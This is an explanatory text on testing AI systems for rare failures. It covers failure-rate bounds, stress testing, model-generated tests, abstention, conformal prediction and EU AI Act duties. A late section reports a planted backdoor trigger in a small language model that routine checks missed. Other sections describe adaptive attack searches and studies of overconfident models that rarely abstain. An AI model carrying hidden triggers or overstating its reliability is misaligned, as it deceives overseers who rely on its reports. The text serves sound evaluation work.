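With 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1 per cent. To support "below 0.1 per cent", the owner would need about 3,000 clean trials. If one trial failed, she would need about 470 trials instead of 300 to support "below 1 per cent".

A clean record, like a highest score, is weaker evidence if the owner has tested many systems. If twenty systems each fail on 1 per cent of requests, at least one of them will probably have a clean record over 300 trials by luck.

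### How many miles without a death?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. People in the United States drove nearly 3 trillion miles a year, with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher, the cars would have to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

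That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure the fatality rate to within 20 per cent. The relative error after x deaths is about 1.96/√x, so the estimate requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If a fleet really were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, it would have to drive even farther to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that it was safer.

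| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries | Miles needed for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than people's, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than people's, if truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

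Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety from fatal crashes before the cars went on sale. Waymo's driverless cars have since covered 271.3 million miles, close to the table's smallest figure for deaths, but they drove those miles after release. The table also shows why a developer can learn quickly about common failures but hardly at all about rare ones.

### The assumptions behind the bound

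A bound on the failure rate found by testing applies to real use only if the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use. On a mailing list for safety engineers, a participant calculated that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could show that a fleet crashes no more often than people do. Martyn Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, added that the cars must meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and with the same frequency.

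Suppose that 5 per cent of real requests at the refund desk are of a kind that the 300 test requests did not include. The system could fail on all of them, so its overall failure rate could be almost 6 per cent, even though the test supports a rate below 1 per cent for the other requests.

The trials must also be independent. If the 300 requests are 30 rewordings of each of ten originals, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials, for which the bound is 26 per cent. In the driving calculation, one crash can kill several people, so deaths aren't independent events either. The blog Driverless Future counted fatal crashes instead, which changed the result only slightly, to 291 million miles.

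Someone must also notice every failure. If the staff who check the decisions catch only half of the wrong ones, no recorded failures in 300 requests supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 2 per cent. The system must also stay the same during the test and afterwards.

The calculation also leaves out what the tester knew beforehand. A message on the same mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, and asks how much the miles driven without a failure add to the confidence those precautions justify. Suppose the refund system fails on either 0.1 or 2 per cent of requests, and the owner thinks the two rates equally likely before the test. Three hundred trials without a failure raise the probability of the lower rate from 50 to 99.7 per cent. If she had given it only a 1 per cent chance at the start, the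 same trials would raise that to 76 per cent. Earlier evidence can therefore reduce the testing she needs, but she has to be able to defend her starting probability.

### Testing pairs of conditions

A tester who can't wait for rare cases to turn up could try to construct all of them. Suppose the owner lists ten conditions that might affect a decision, such as the age of the order, the payment method and the type of discount, and gives each of them five possible values. The number of combinations is

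5^10 = 9,765,625

An employee who works 2,000 hours a year and takes one minute to check each decision would need 81 years to check them all. An eleventh condition would multiply that time by five.

*Combinatorial testing* reduces the number of tests by covering every combination of values for any two conditions, rather than for all ten. Ten conditions with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, one for each pair. A program repeatedly picks a test that covers as many of the remaining combinations as possible, until none remain. Covering them all takes at least 25 tests, and a few dozen are enough.

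A smaller example with three yes-or-no conditions shows how this works. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Discount code | Damaged item | Bought as a gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Test 4 will reveal a failure that happens whenever an order has both a discount code and a damaged item, but none of the tests will reveal one that happens only when all three answers are yes. The owner would need at least 125 tests to cover all combinations of three conditions in the larger example.

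The case for stopping at two or three conditions is that most faults in practice need only a few to trigger them. In 2004, Rick Kuhn and colleagues at NIST examined reports of faults in ordinary software. One or two conditions were enough to trigger 97 per cent of the faults in medical devices, 76 per cent in a web browser and 70 per cent in a web server. None of the faults needed more than six. These figures may not hold for a language model, whose answer can depend on many small features of the wording together, so the method is better suited to the order record than to the customer's message.

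### Adaptive stress testing

When events unfold over time, even pairs become hard to list. A pedestrian may hesitate, step forward and stop while a car's camera briefly fails to detect them. *Adaptive stress testing* uses a simulator to search for the sequence of events most likely to end in failure.

The tester connects the system to a simulator and specifies how likely each disturbance is, such as a sudden movement or an error in a sensor reading. At each moment of the simulation, a search program chooses the disturbances and the system responds. The program receives a high score if the run ends in a failure, a lower score the more improbable its disturbances were, and a penalty if the run ends safely. It uses these scores to choose better disturbances in the next run. If the disturbances x₁ to x_T are independent, it is looking for a failure with the highest value of

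p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T)

For example, suppose a car hits a pedestrian when the pedestrian stops suddenly (probability 0.01) and the camera misses them twice in a row (0.05 each time). The probability of this sequence is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 40,000, so random simulation would need about 40,000 runs to produce it once. A search that learns from near misses may need far fewer. If another crash requires the pedestrian to leap backwards into the road, with a probability of 1 in a million, the search should rank the first crash higher because the developer has more reason to fix it.

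Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 and tried it on a prototype system that warns pilots of collisions. They counted it as a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their search found more of these failures than random simulation did, and the failures it found were more likely to happen.

A tester can estimate a failure rate from a search of this kind by correcting for how the search chose the disturbances. If the search makes a pedestrian stop suddenly in half of its runs, but real pedestrians do so once in 1,000 crossings, each resulting crash should count as 0.001/0.5, or 1/500, of a crash. Feng and colleagues (2023) weighted crashes this way in tests with simulated traffic that they had trained to behave dangerously at critical moments. They estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times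 faster than ordinary driving tests would.

Both the search and the correction depend on the simulator's accuracy. If it contains no police officers who direct traffic by hand, the search will never find that the car ignores them. If its pedestrians stop suddenly ten times too often, the estimated rate will be wrong even if the correction is calculated properly.

### Models that propose the tests

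No simulator covers everything that people might ask a language model to do, so *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses one language model, the "scientist", to propose tasks for another, the "subject". A program keeps an archive of tasks, beginning with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. In each round, it shows the scientist some of these tasks, and the scientist writes a new kind of task with instructions and a way to score the answers. The scientist then compares its proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. The subject attempts each remaining task several times, which guards against reading too much into one answer. The program records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a failure mode.

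In the main experiment, GPT-4o both wrote the tasks and attempted them. In 5,000 rounds, it produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about 10 cents per task. It solved a logic riddle with 17 clues, but it failed to replace "dog" with "cat" in a sentence when the instructions were also to reverse the words and capitalise each one.

People judged 92.2 per cent of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on the answers mostly matched the automatic judge's, with an F1 score of 0.86. However, the automatic judge overrated the answers slightly and agreed with people less on very difficult tasks. The results are therefore least reliable for the hardest tasks, where a tester most needs to know whether the model succeeded.

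Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, shorten such a survey by testing only some abilities. Their scientist model divided mathematics into 78 abilities and wrote 8,529 tasks. The method places the abilities on a map, with similar descriptions close together, and estimates a model's score on an untested ability from the scores nearby. It then tests the ability that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. The method assumes that similar abilities have similar scores, so it could miss a weakness surrounded by strengths.

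Afkanpour and colleagues also solved 180 of the tasks by hand to check the automatic verification. It had accepted 159, of which one was faulty, and rejected 21, of which 14 were sound. They warn that a single scientist model can introduce systematic errors, and suggest using several.

Other methods concentrate on failures. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, start with questions from existing benchmarks and have a language model write new ones, either on unexplored topics or as small variations on a question already tried. To decide which question to build on next, the program gives each one a score:

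share of its new versions that the model failed + β × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the program has tried building on that question, N is the number of times it has tried building on the question one step back in the search, and β sets how strongly it favours less-explored questions. Suppose N is 12 and β is 1. A question with six failures in ten tries scores 1.10, and a question with one failure in two tries scores 1.61. The program chooses the second because two tries give little information about it.

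Huang and colleagues ran 100 tests per benchmark on each of 12 models, then grouped failures with similar causes. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failures on the original benchmarks formed two groups, while those from the search formed 11. Human reviewers judged 93.6 per cent of the reference answers correct. Wrong reference answers matter more for stronger models, which make fewer real mistakes. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 failed 29 per cent of the questions on average. If 6.4 per cent of the questions had wrong reference answers, these could account for up to about a fifth of its apparent failures.

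### Why a search does not give a failure rate

A search concentrates tests where failures seem likely, so the share of its tests that fail is not an estimate of how often the system fails in use. Suppose the refund system fails on half of all bundle returns, which make up 1 per cent of requests, and on 0.5 per cent of everything else. Its overall failure rate is about 1 per cent. Once a search has found this weakness, 80 of its next 100 tests might be bundle returns, and about 40 of the 100 would fail.

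The results also depend on who writes the tests. When Huang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with questions derived from one benchmark, it failed 38 per cent of those written by GPT-5.2, 28 per cent of those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 67 per cent of those written by Llama 3.3. *CART* (2026), which uses an adaptive search to attack language models, warns that the share of tests the search devotes to a weakness is not an estimate of how common that weakness is in the real world.

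Nobody knows how likely a customer is to write each message that a language model invents, so the correction that works in a driving simulator can't be used here. Instead, once the search has revealed the trouble with bundle returns, the owner can estimate how often they lead to failures by counting them in her records and testing a random sample of them. If they make up 1 per cent of requests and the system fails on half of them, failures on bundle returns affect 0.5 per cent of all requests. This figure leaves out weaknesses that the search missed, so she also needs to test a random sample of all requests.

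A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret, because the tester may have tried the wrong inputs. In *CART*, fixed and adaptive tests differed most where models almost never failed on the original wording, because reworded versions exposed more weaknesses. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trained a model to write questions that image-reading models would get wrong. Its questions covered 126 skills, while those from the other methods covered at most 109. No other method had explored 11 of the 126 skills, and the tested model failed about half of the questions on those 11.

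Even a long search may stop too early. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, about 20 per cent of the tasks GPT-4o proposed were still new after 5,000 rounds. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed the tasks for testing GPT-4o, the search found 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups, compared with 1,330 in 25 when GPT-4o proposed them itself.

The 3/n bound does not apply to 300 failed attempts to break a system, because the attempts are not a random sample of use. The failed attempts may still be encouraging if the search is known to be good at finding faults. The system's owner could check this by asking a colleague to secretly add 20 faults to a copy of the system, each of which causes wrong decisions. If the search finds only 12, it is probably missing real faults too. If it finds all 20, she has learned less, because the real faults may be ones her colleague would not have thought of.

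## Systems that signal when a case is beyond them

Once testing has shown that the refund system fails on bundle returns, the owner can write a rule that sends them to staff, but she can't do this for a weakness that nobody has found. The system could still help with those cases if it could detect which decisions it was likely to get wrong. It could then use *abstention*, which means declining to decide a case and passing it to a person or another process.

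### Deciding some cases and passing on the rest

The usual method is to give each case a confidence score and set a cut-off. The system decides cases at or above the cut-off and passes on the rest. The share of cases it decides is its *coverage*, and the error rate among them is its *selective risk*. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) credits Chow with formalising the trade-off between making errors and rejecting cases, and cites later work by Geifman and El-Yaniv on coverage and selective risk in neural networks.

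Suppose the refund system decides 1,000 requests and gets 60 wrong, an error rate of 6 per cent. The owner then has it pass the 200 requests with the lowest confidence to staff. If these include 45 of the 60 errors, the error rate among the remaining 800 is

15 / 800 = 1.9 per cent

If the score were no better than chance, the 200 requests would include only about 12 errors, and the error rate would stay at 6 per cent.

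The result also depends on the shop's staff. The system would have decided 155 of those 200 requests correctly, so passing them on helps only if staff get more than 155 right. If staff get 95 per cent of them right, the shop gets 975 of the 1,000 requests right. But the requests may be hard for people too, and if staff get only 80 per cent right, the total is 945, hardly better than the 940 the system gets right alone.

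Raising the cut-off brings diminishing returns. If the next 100 requests sent for review contain only five errors and each review costs £4, the owner pays £80 for each error staff could correct.

The scheme works only if the errors tend to have low confidence. Suppose some customers start to send forged courier reports saying that a parcel arrived crushed. The reports look genuine, so the system pays with 99 per cent confidence. If 40 of the next 1,000 requests use this trick, in place of requests that the system used to decide correctly, it still decides 800 requests but gets 55 wrong:

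55 / 800 = 6.9 per cent

Staff still receive 200 requests containing about 45 errors, so they notice no change. A higher cut-off would hardly help, because the forged reports would be among the last cases to fall below it. The owner is more likely to find them by auditing some of the system's high-confidence decisions. A random sample of 50 from the 800 has a 93 per cent chance of including at least one forged report, though the auditor still has to recognise it.

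### What a confidence score means

Like the predictions based on ability profiles, a confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. But a well-calibrated score isn't necessarily useful for deciding when to abstain. A system that reports 94 per cent confidence in every decision and gets 94 per cent right is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't help identify errors because it is the same for right and wrong decisions. Another system might report 60 per cent for every right decision and 50 per cent for every wrong one. Its calibration is poor, but it would avoid every error by abstaining whenever its confidence was below 55 per cent.

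For abstention, the order of the scores matters more than their values, provided the owner chooses the cut-off using cases with known answers. The scores need to be calibrated when the owner uses the values themselves, for example to calculate the expected cost of an error.

She can use past results to correct a badly calibrated confidence score. If the system reported about 95 per cent confidence in a set of decisions and was right in 80 per cent of them, she can treat a score of 95 as 80. The correction may fail on new kinds of request. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* cites a study by Kamath and colleagues in which a model's raw confidence was unreliable on questions from an unfamiliar domain.

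### How well current models predict their own failures

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, except among Anthropic's Claude models. The models chose which tasks to attempt roughly rationally given their own estimates of success, but they chose poorly because those estimates were too high. After failing at some tasks, only some models lowered their estimates and chose better.

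Studies of 2026 models also find overconfidence. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. It chose conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50 per cent chance of proving or disproving. Its estimates averaged 61.7 per cent, but it succeeded on 10.3 per cent.

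Khaitan and colleagues also report a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The model scored 0.351, while estimating 50 per cent for every problem would have scored 0.25. Because the model chose the problems by its own estimates, the sample over-represents those whose chances of success it overestimated. The result therefore exaggerates its overconfidence about conjectures in general, but the same bias will affect anyone who lets a model choose its own tasks.

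*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested leading models from six companies on questions with buried evidence. Of the 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, 120 had a confidence of 80 or more out of 100, and only 15 had a confidence below 50. No model abstained, though the test gave no credit for abstaining. These figures alone don't prove poor calibration, because a model that always reported 90 and was right 90 per cent of the time would also report 90 for every wrong answer. But on the version without buried evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90 or more. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5, but only 82.9 per cent of them were right.

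Even an overconfident score can be useful with the right cut-off. In a pilot, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about legal holdings, meaning what a court had decided. Some questions had no correct option, and the model could abstain. It still chose an option in 60 per cent of these, with an average confidence of 91 per cent. Rejecting answers with confidence below 90 per cent greatly reduced these wrong choices, but finding that cut-off requires questions with known answers.

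A test that treats "I don't know" as no better than a wrong guess gives models little incentive to abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, therefore penalises wrong answers but not abstention. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a live ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79 per cent of questions correct and an overall score of 67. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, it answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it didn't get right. A different model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, has the lowest hallucination rate, a measure of how readily a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

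### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses cases with known answers to set a cut-off that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the refund system also sorts requests by reason: damaged, wrong item or change of mind. It gives each reason a probability. The owner will accept a 10 per cent chance of ruling out the correct reason, and she has 99 past requests, none of them used to train the system, for which staff have recorded the correct reason. She proceeds as follows:

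1. For each of the 99 requests, she subtracts from 1 the probability that the system gave to the correct reason. A probability of 0.8 gives a score of 0.2. A high score means that the system thought the correct reason unlikely.
2. She sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90. This 90th smallest score is the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For a new request, she scores all three reasons in the same way and keeps those that score 0.70 or less, which means those with a probability of at least 0.30.
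4. If exactly one reason remains, the system uses it. Otherwise, it passes the request to staff.

If the system gives probabilities of 0.85 to "damaged", 0.10 to "wrong item" and 0.05 to "change of mind", only "damaged" remains. If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, both "damaged" and "wrong item" remain, and staff decide.

The procedure guarantees at least a 90 per cent probability that the reasons she keeps include the correct one. This assumes that the 99 old requests and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. Random draws from the same unchanging stream of requests satisfy this. Leaving ties aside, the new request's score for its correct reason is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. She keeps the correct reason whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90 per cent.

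This argument holds even if the system is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. With a poor system, she would keep several reasons for most requests, and staff would have to decide those requests.

As *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains, the 90 per cent is an average over new cases and over the sets of calibration cases that someone might have drawn. The owner has only one set, and its 99 requests may be unusually easy. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) studies how much the true rate varies from set to set. With 99 calibration cases, the true rate will be between about 85 and 94 per cent for nine sets in ten. With 999, the range narrows to about 88 to 92 per cent.

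The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to each kind of request. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) notes that the rate can be above the target for easy cases and far below it for hard ones. If 800 of 1,000 requests are easy and the method keeps the correct reason for 98 per cent of them, it can do so for only 58 per cent of the other 200 and still average 90 per cent. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no useful method can give the guarantee for every individual case without further assumptions about the data. But the owner can get the guarantee for a group that worries her, such as bundle returns, by drawing a separate calibration set from that group.

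It also does not limit the error rate among the requests that the system decides. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* makes this point about conformal methods of abstention, which can limit the overall chance of releasing a wrong answer but not the share of released answers that are wrong. Suppose the owner's method rules out the correct reason in 100 of 1,000 requests, and the system decides 600. All 100 errors could be among those 600, an error rate of 17 per cent.

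A distribution shift breaks the assumption of exchangeability. If none of the 99 old requests included a forged courier report, the guarantee doesn't cover new requests that include one.

### Testing the system and its reviewers together

An owner who plans to have the system hand some cases to people has to test the whole arrangement, including those people. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method for this and applies it to 16 agent systems on one job, auditing hospital records. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. In each of 750 cases, the agent answered a question such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer yes, no, that data were missing, or that the case was medically ambiguous, and it had to state its confidence.

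The rule accepted an answer if the agent's stated confidence reached a cut-off and sent it to a clinician otherwise. Clinicians did not actually review these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that they would be right 90 per cent of the time. If a share c of the answers is accepted and a share a of those is correct, the combined success rate is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × 0.9

For example, 70.4 per cent of the answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were accepted, and about 83.8 per cent of those were correct, so R was 85.6 per cent.

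The target was 76 per cent. For each system, the researchers used half of the cases to choose the cut-off that sent the fewest cases to review while reaching 81 per cent, a margin of five points. They then fixed the cut-off and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of its confidence interval was at least 76 per cent. Across a range of targets, 95 per cent of the cut-offs they tried qualified with the margin, and 46 per cent without it.

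Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified. These five show the main differences:

| System | Correct without review | Cases sent to review | Correct with review | Lower bound | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only by reviewing every case |
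| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |

Without review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence values were worse for separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, which left few possible cut-offs, and none met the target without sending every case to a clinician. GLM-5.2 was as accurate as any system in the study, but it failed because its cut-off sent few cases to review and its estimated success rate was then too close to the target.

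The results depend heavily on the assumption about clinicians. If clinicians were right only 80 per cent of the time, nine of the 16 systems would have to send them every case to meet the target. The 76 per cent target is also low for medical work, and under the original assumption no cut-off could raise the success rate above 90 per cent.

An agent can also reach the right answer by a faulty process, for instance without checking whether the patient was already on dialysis. When Chatrath and colleagues counted answers with disqualifying process defects as failures, the systems' success rates without review fell by 4.5 to 13.1 percentage points. Across all the targets they tried, the average share of cases sent to review rose from 53.0 to 69.8 per cent. GLM-5.2, however, now qualified at the 76 per cent target. The stricter criterion led to a more cautious cut-off, which sent 44.8 per cent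 of the system's cases to review instead of 10.9 per cent.

The researchers also tried sending every "missing data" or "ambiguous" answer to review, whatever the agent's confidence, and applying a cut-off only to the rest. This needed slightly less review on average (48.9 per cent of cases, compared with 53.0), although they had expected it to waste clinicians' time. Agents were wrong more often when they gave these answers, so the kind of answer helped to predict errors in a way that confidence alone did not. The refund desk could likewise combine a confidence cut-off with a rule for bundle returns.

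### Signals before the answer

Besides a model's own statement of confidence, there may be earlier signals that a case is beyond it. In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) looked for them in four open models that write out their reasoning before answering. They counted confident phrases in the reasoning, such as "I think it's correct", and uncertain ones, such as "I'm not 100% sure". On competition mathematics, the answer was always wrong when uncertain phrases dominated near the end of the reasoning. When confident phrases dominated, it was right 80 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

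Zhang and colleagues found another signal before the reasoning began. As a model processes a question, it computes a long list of internal numbers called a hidden state. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the hidden state at the end of the question whether the model would solve it. The classifier was right about 97 to 99 per cent of the time on a mixture of mathematics questions, half of which the model had solved.

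The signal was weaker on other tasks. With one classifier per model, accuracy was 70 to 89 per cent on school mathematics, 77 to 94 per cent on coding problems and 81 to 94 per cent on graduate-level science questions. The researchers acknowledge that the hidden state may partly reflect how difficult a question is, rather than a limit specific to the model. Classifiers that used only a question's source, or features such as its length and notation, were right 56 to 72 per cent of the time, so those features don't explain most of the result. A sign of difficulty may still be enough for deciding when to stop.

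Zhang and colleagues used both signals to stop reasoning that was likely to fail and have the model outline an approach instead. With a limit of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), the better method for each model reduced the text generated on questions the model would have got wrong by 62.7 to 93.6 per cent. Overall accuracy fell by at most 3.1 percentage points. Instructing the models to admit when a problem was too hard did not change how often they did so.

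All four models were small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters. The method also needs either the full written reasoning or the hidden states, and a business that buys access to a closed model may get neither.

In long tasks, a system's warning may come too late to save much work. *Last Step Matters* (2026), which tested five models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, concludes that uncertainty early in a long task can't predict failure. Barkan and colleagues found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a task.

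Recognising a hard task is different from recognising a failing attempt. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates the two in small agents that carry out household tasks in a simulated, text-based world. The agents' confidence distinguished easy tasks from hard ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. But when some attempts at the same task succeeded and others failed, their confidence at the first step did not predict which would fail (AUROC of 0.40 and 0.53). Over the whole attempt, the number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than the agents' confidence did. A refund desk could use the same signal by passing on any conversation that runs much longer than usual.

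### The competence envelope

All these signals can fail when conditions change, so some researchers want the system to monitor the conditions as well as its own confidence. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) define a *competence envelope* as the range of conditions in which the system's predictions are reliable enough and the explanations of how it reaches them are faithful and stable enough. They consider four kinds of stress: changes in the data, too little training data, deliberate tampering, and limited computing power or memory.

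A conformal guarantee can weaken when the data change. In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on January messages from Telegram channels that report on war, to predict which messages people would forward most. Its conformal sets were supposed to contain the correct answer 90 per cent of the time. They did so 93 per cent of the time in January but only 82 per cent by May, while the share of confident errors rose from 2 to 9 per cent.

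Shakhovska and colleagues then built a monitor that works without correct answers for the messages the classifier handles in use. It combines the classifier's uncertainty with measures of how far the new data differ from the old and how much the features behind its decisions have changed. When the classifier answered only the 70 per cent of messages that the monitor rated least risky, its error rate fell, but only from 29 to 23 per cent. The monitor's risk ratings also tended to rise and fall with the true error rate over time, although this comparison covered only a handful of periods.

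In other experiments, they combined predictions from different sources, such as a post's text and data about its author, and then corrupted one source. Giving more weight to the more confident prediction was no better than a plain average, because the corrupted source produced confident but wrong predictions. Giving less weight to a source whose data had changed worked better. When the text was corrupted in a set of posts about climate, the error rate was 31 per cent with this method and 45 per cent with either of the others.

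They also prove that some failures can't be detected by any test of a model's predictions on the original data. Suppose two refund systems make identical decisions, with identical confidence, on every past request, but one of them would accept any courier report as true. If no past request included such a report, the owner can't use accuracy, calibration or conformal coverage to tell the two systems apart. She would have to test them on new kinds of request or examine how they reach their decisions.

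Examining how a model decides doesn't always reveal the problem either. In one experiment, researchers planted a phrase in a simple classifier's training data so that it learned to give a particular answer whenever the phrase appeared. The classifier's accuracy on validation data rose, but the features it relied on changed noticeably. When they planted a trigger in a small language model, the same kind of check on ordinary inputs did not reveal the trigger.

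The rest of the envelope is a proposal. Shakhovska and colleagues want each system to carry a certificate that states whether current conditions are inside its envelope and what the system should do if they are not. The system might abstain, pass the case to a person, or fall back on a simpler model or fixed rules. They suggest assessing damaged buildings after a disaster as a demanding test, because all four kinds of stress can occur at once.

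Even without a certificate, the refund desk could adopt the simplest part of this, which is monitoring its requests for changes. If courier reports normally accompany 2 per cent of requests, the 40 forgeries would raise that to 6 per cent, and a weekly count would show the increase even while the system reported 99 per cent confidence. The count wouldn't show which reports were forged, but the owner could have staff check all of them until she found out.

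## What regulators require to be fixed before release

The owner of the refund desk can choose her own pass mark and change it after seeing the results. Companies that sell AI systems for hiring staff or examining patients have less freedom. The European Union's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, both require companies to state what a product is for and to test it before release. Both also let companies plan some later changes in advance.

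The AI Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. Examples in the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Refund decisions are not among them. The hiring tool in Holmes and colleagues' example, which ranks applicants for a rail operator, would be high-risk. In the Act's terms, the company that makes the tool is the *provider* and the rail operator is the *deployer*.

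### Purpose, metrics and thresholds

The provider's duties depend on the system's *intended purpose*. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, technical documents and sales materials all count as evidence of it. If the instructions limit the hiring tool to office jobs but the brochure advertises it for any job, the provider may have to show that it works for train controllers too. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose.

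The European Commission's *Article 9* page states that providers must test a high-risk system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The EU AI Act's list of definitions does not include "probabilistic thresholds", but a natural reading is a limit on how often the system may fail, together with a required level of confidence.

Suppose the provider decides that the hiring tool must exclude fewer than 5 per cent of well-qualified applicants, and wants 95 per cent confidence that it does. It tests the tool on 1,000 past applicants whom experienced recruiters judged well qualified. The tool passes if it excludes at most 38 of them, because a tool with a true exclusion rate of 5 per cent would pass less than one time in 20.

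The provider chose both percentages. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but does not specify who decides this. It also does not require the provider to submit its metrics to anyone before the test. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the technical documentation must contain, including the metrics, an explanation of why they are appropriate, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A provider could still run an informal trial, see where its tool does well, choose metrics to match, and then run the official test. Its documents might look just like those of a provider that chose its metrics first.

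According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its life. The article sets no numerical threshold, but the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Annex IV also requires the provider to report accuracy for specific groups of people, which can differ from the overall figure.

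Article 15 also covers systems that keep learning after release. Providers must eliminate feedback loops, in which a system's mistakes affect the data it later learns from, or reduce the risk of them as far as possible. For example, a hiring tool that learns from how well new employees do their jobs gets no such data about applicants it ranked too low, because the company did not hire them. It can therefore repeat the same mistake in the next round of hiring.

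For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider also assesses its own system. The European Commission's *Article 43* page describes this *conformity assessment*, which must show that the system meets the requirements. The hiring tool's provider does it internally, but a provider of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless it has fully followed suitable official standards.

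### What is in force in December 2026

The duties in Articles 9 and 15 were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

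Even then, systems already on the market will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly. If the provider starts selling its hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. The exemption gives a provider a reason to release its system before the deadline and then avoid major changes, even ones that would improve it.

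The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. European standards bodies write *harmonised standards* at the Commission's request, and the EU then officially recognises them. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and were still developing the rest.

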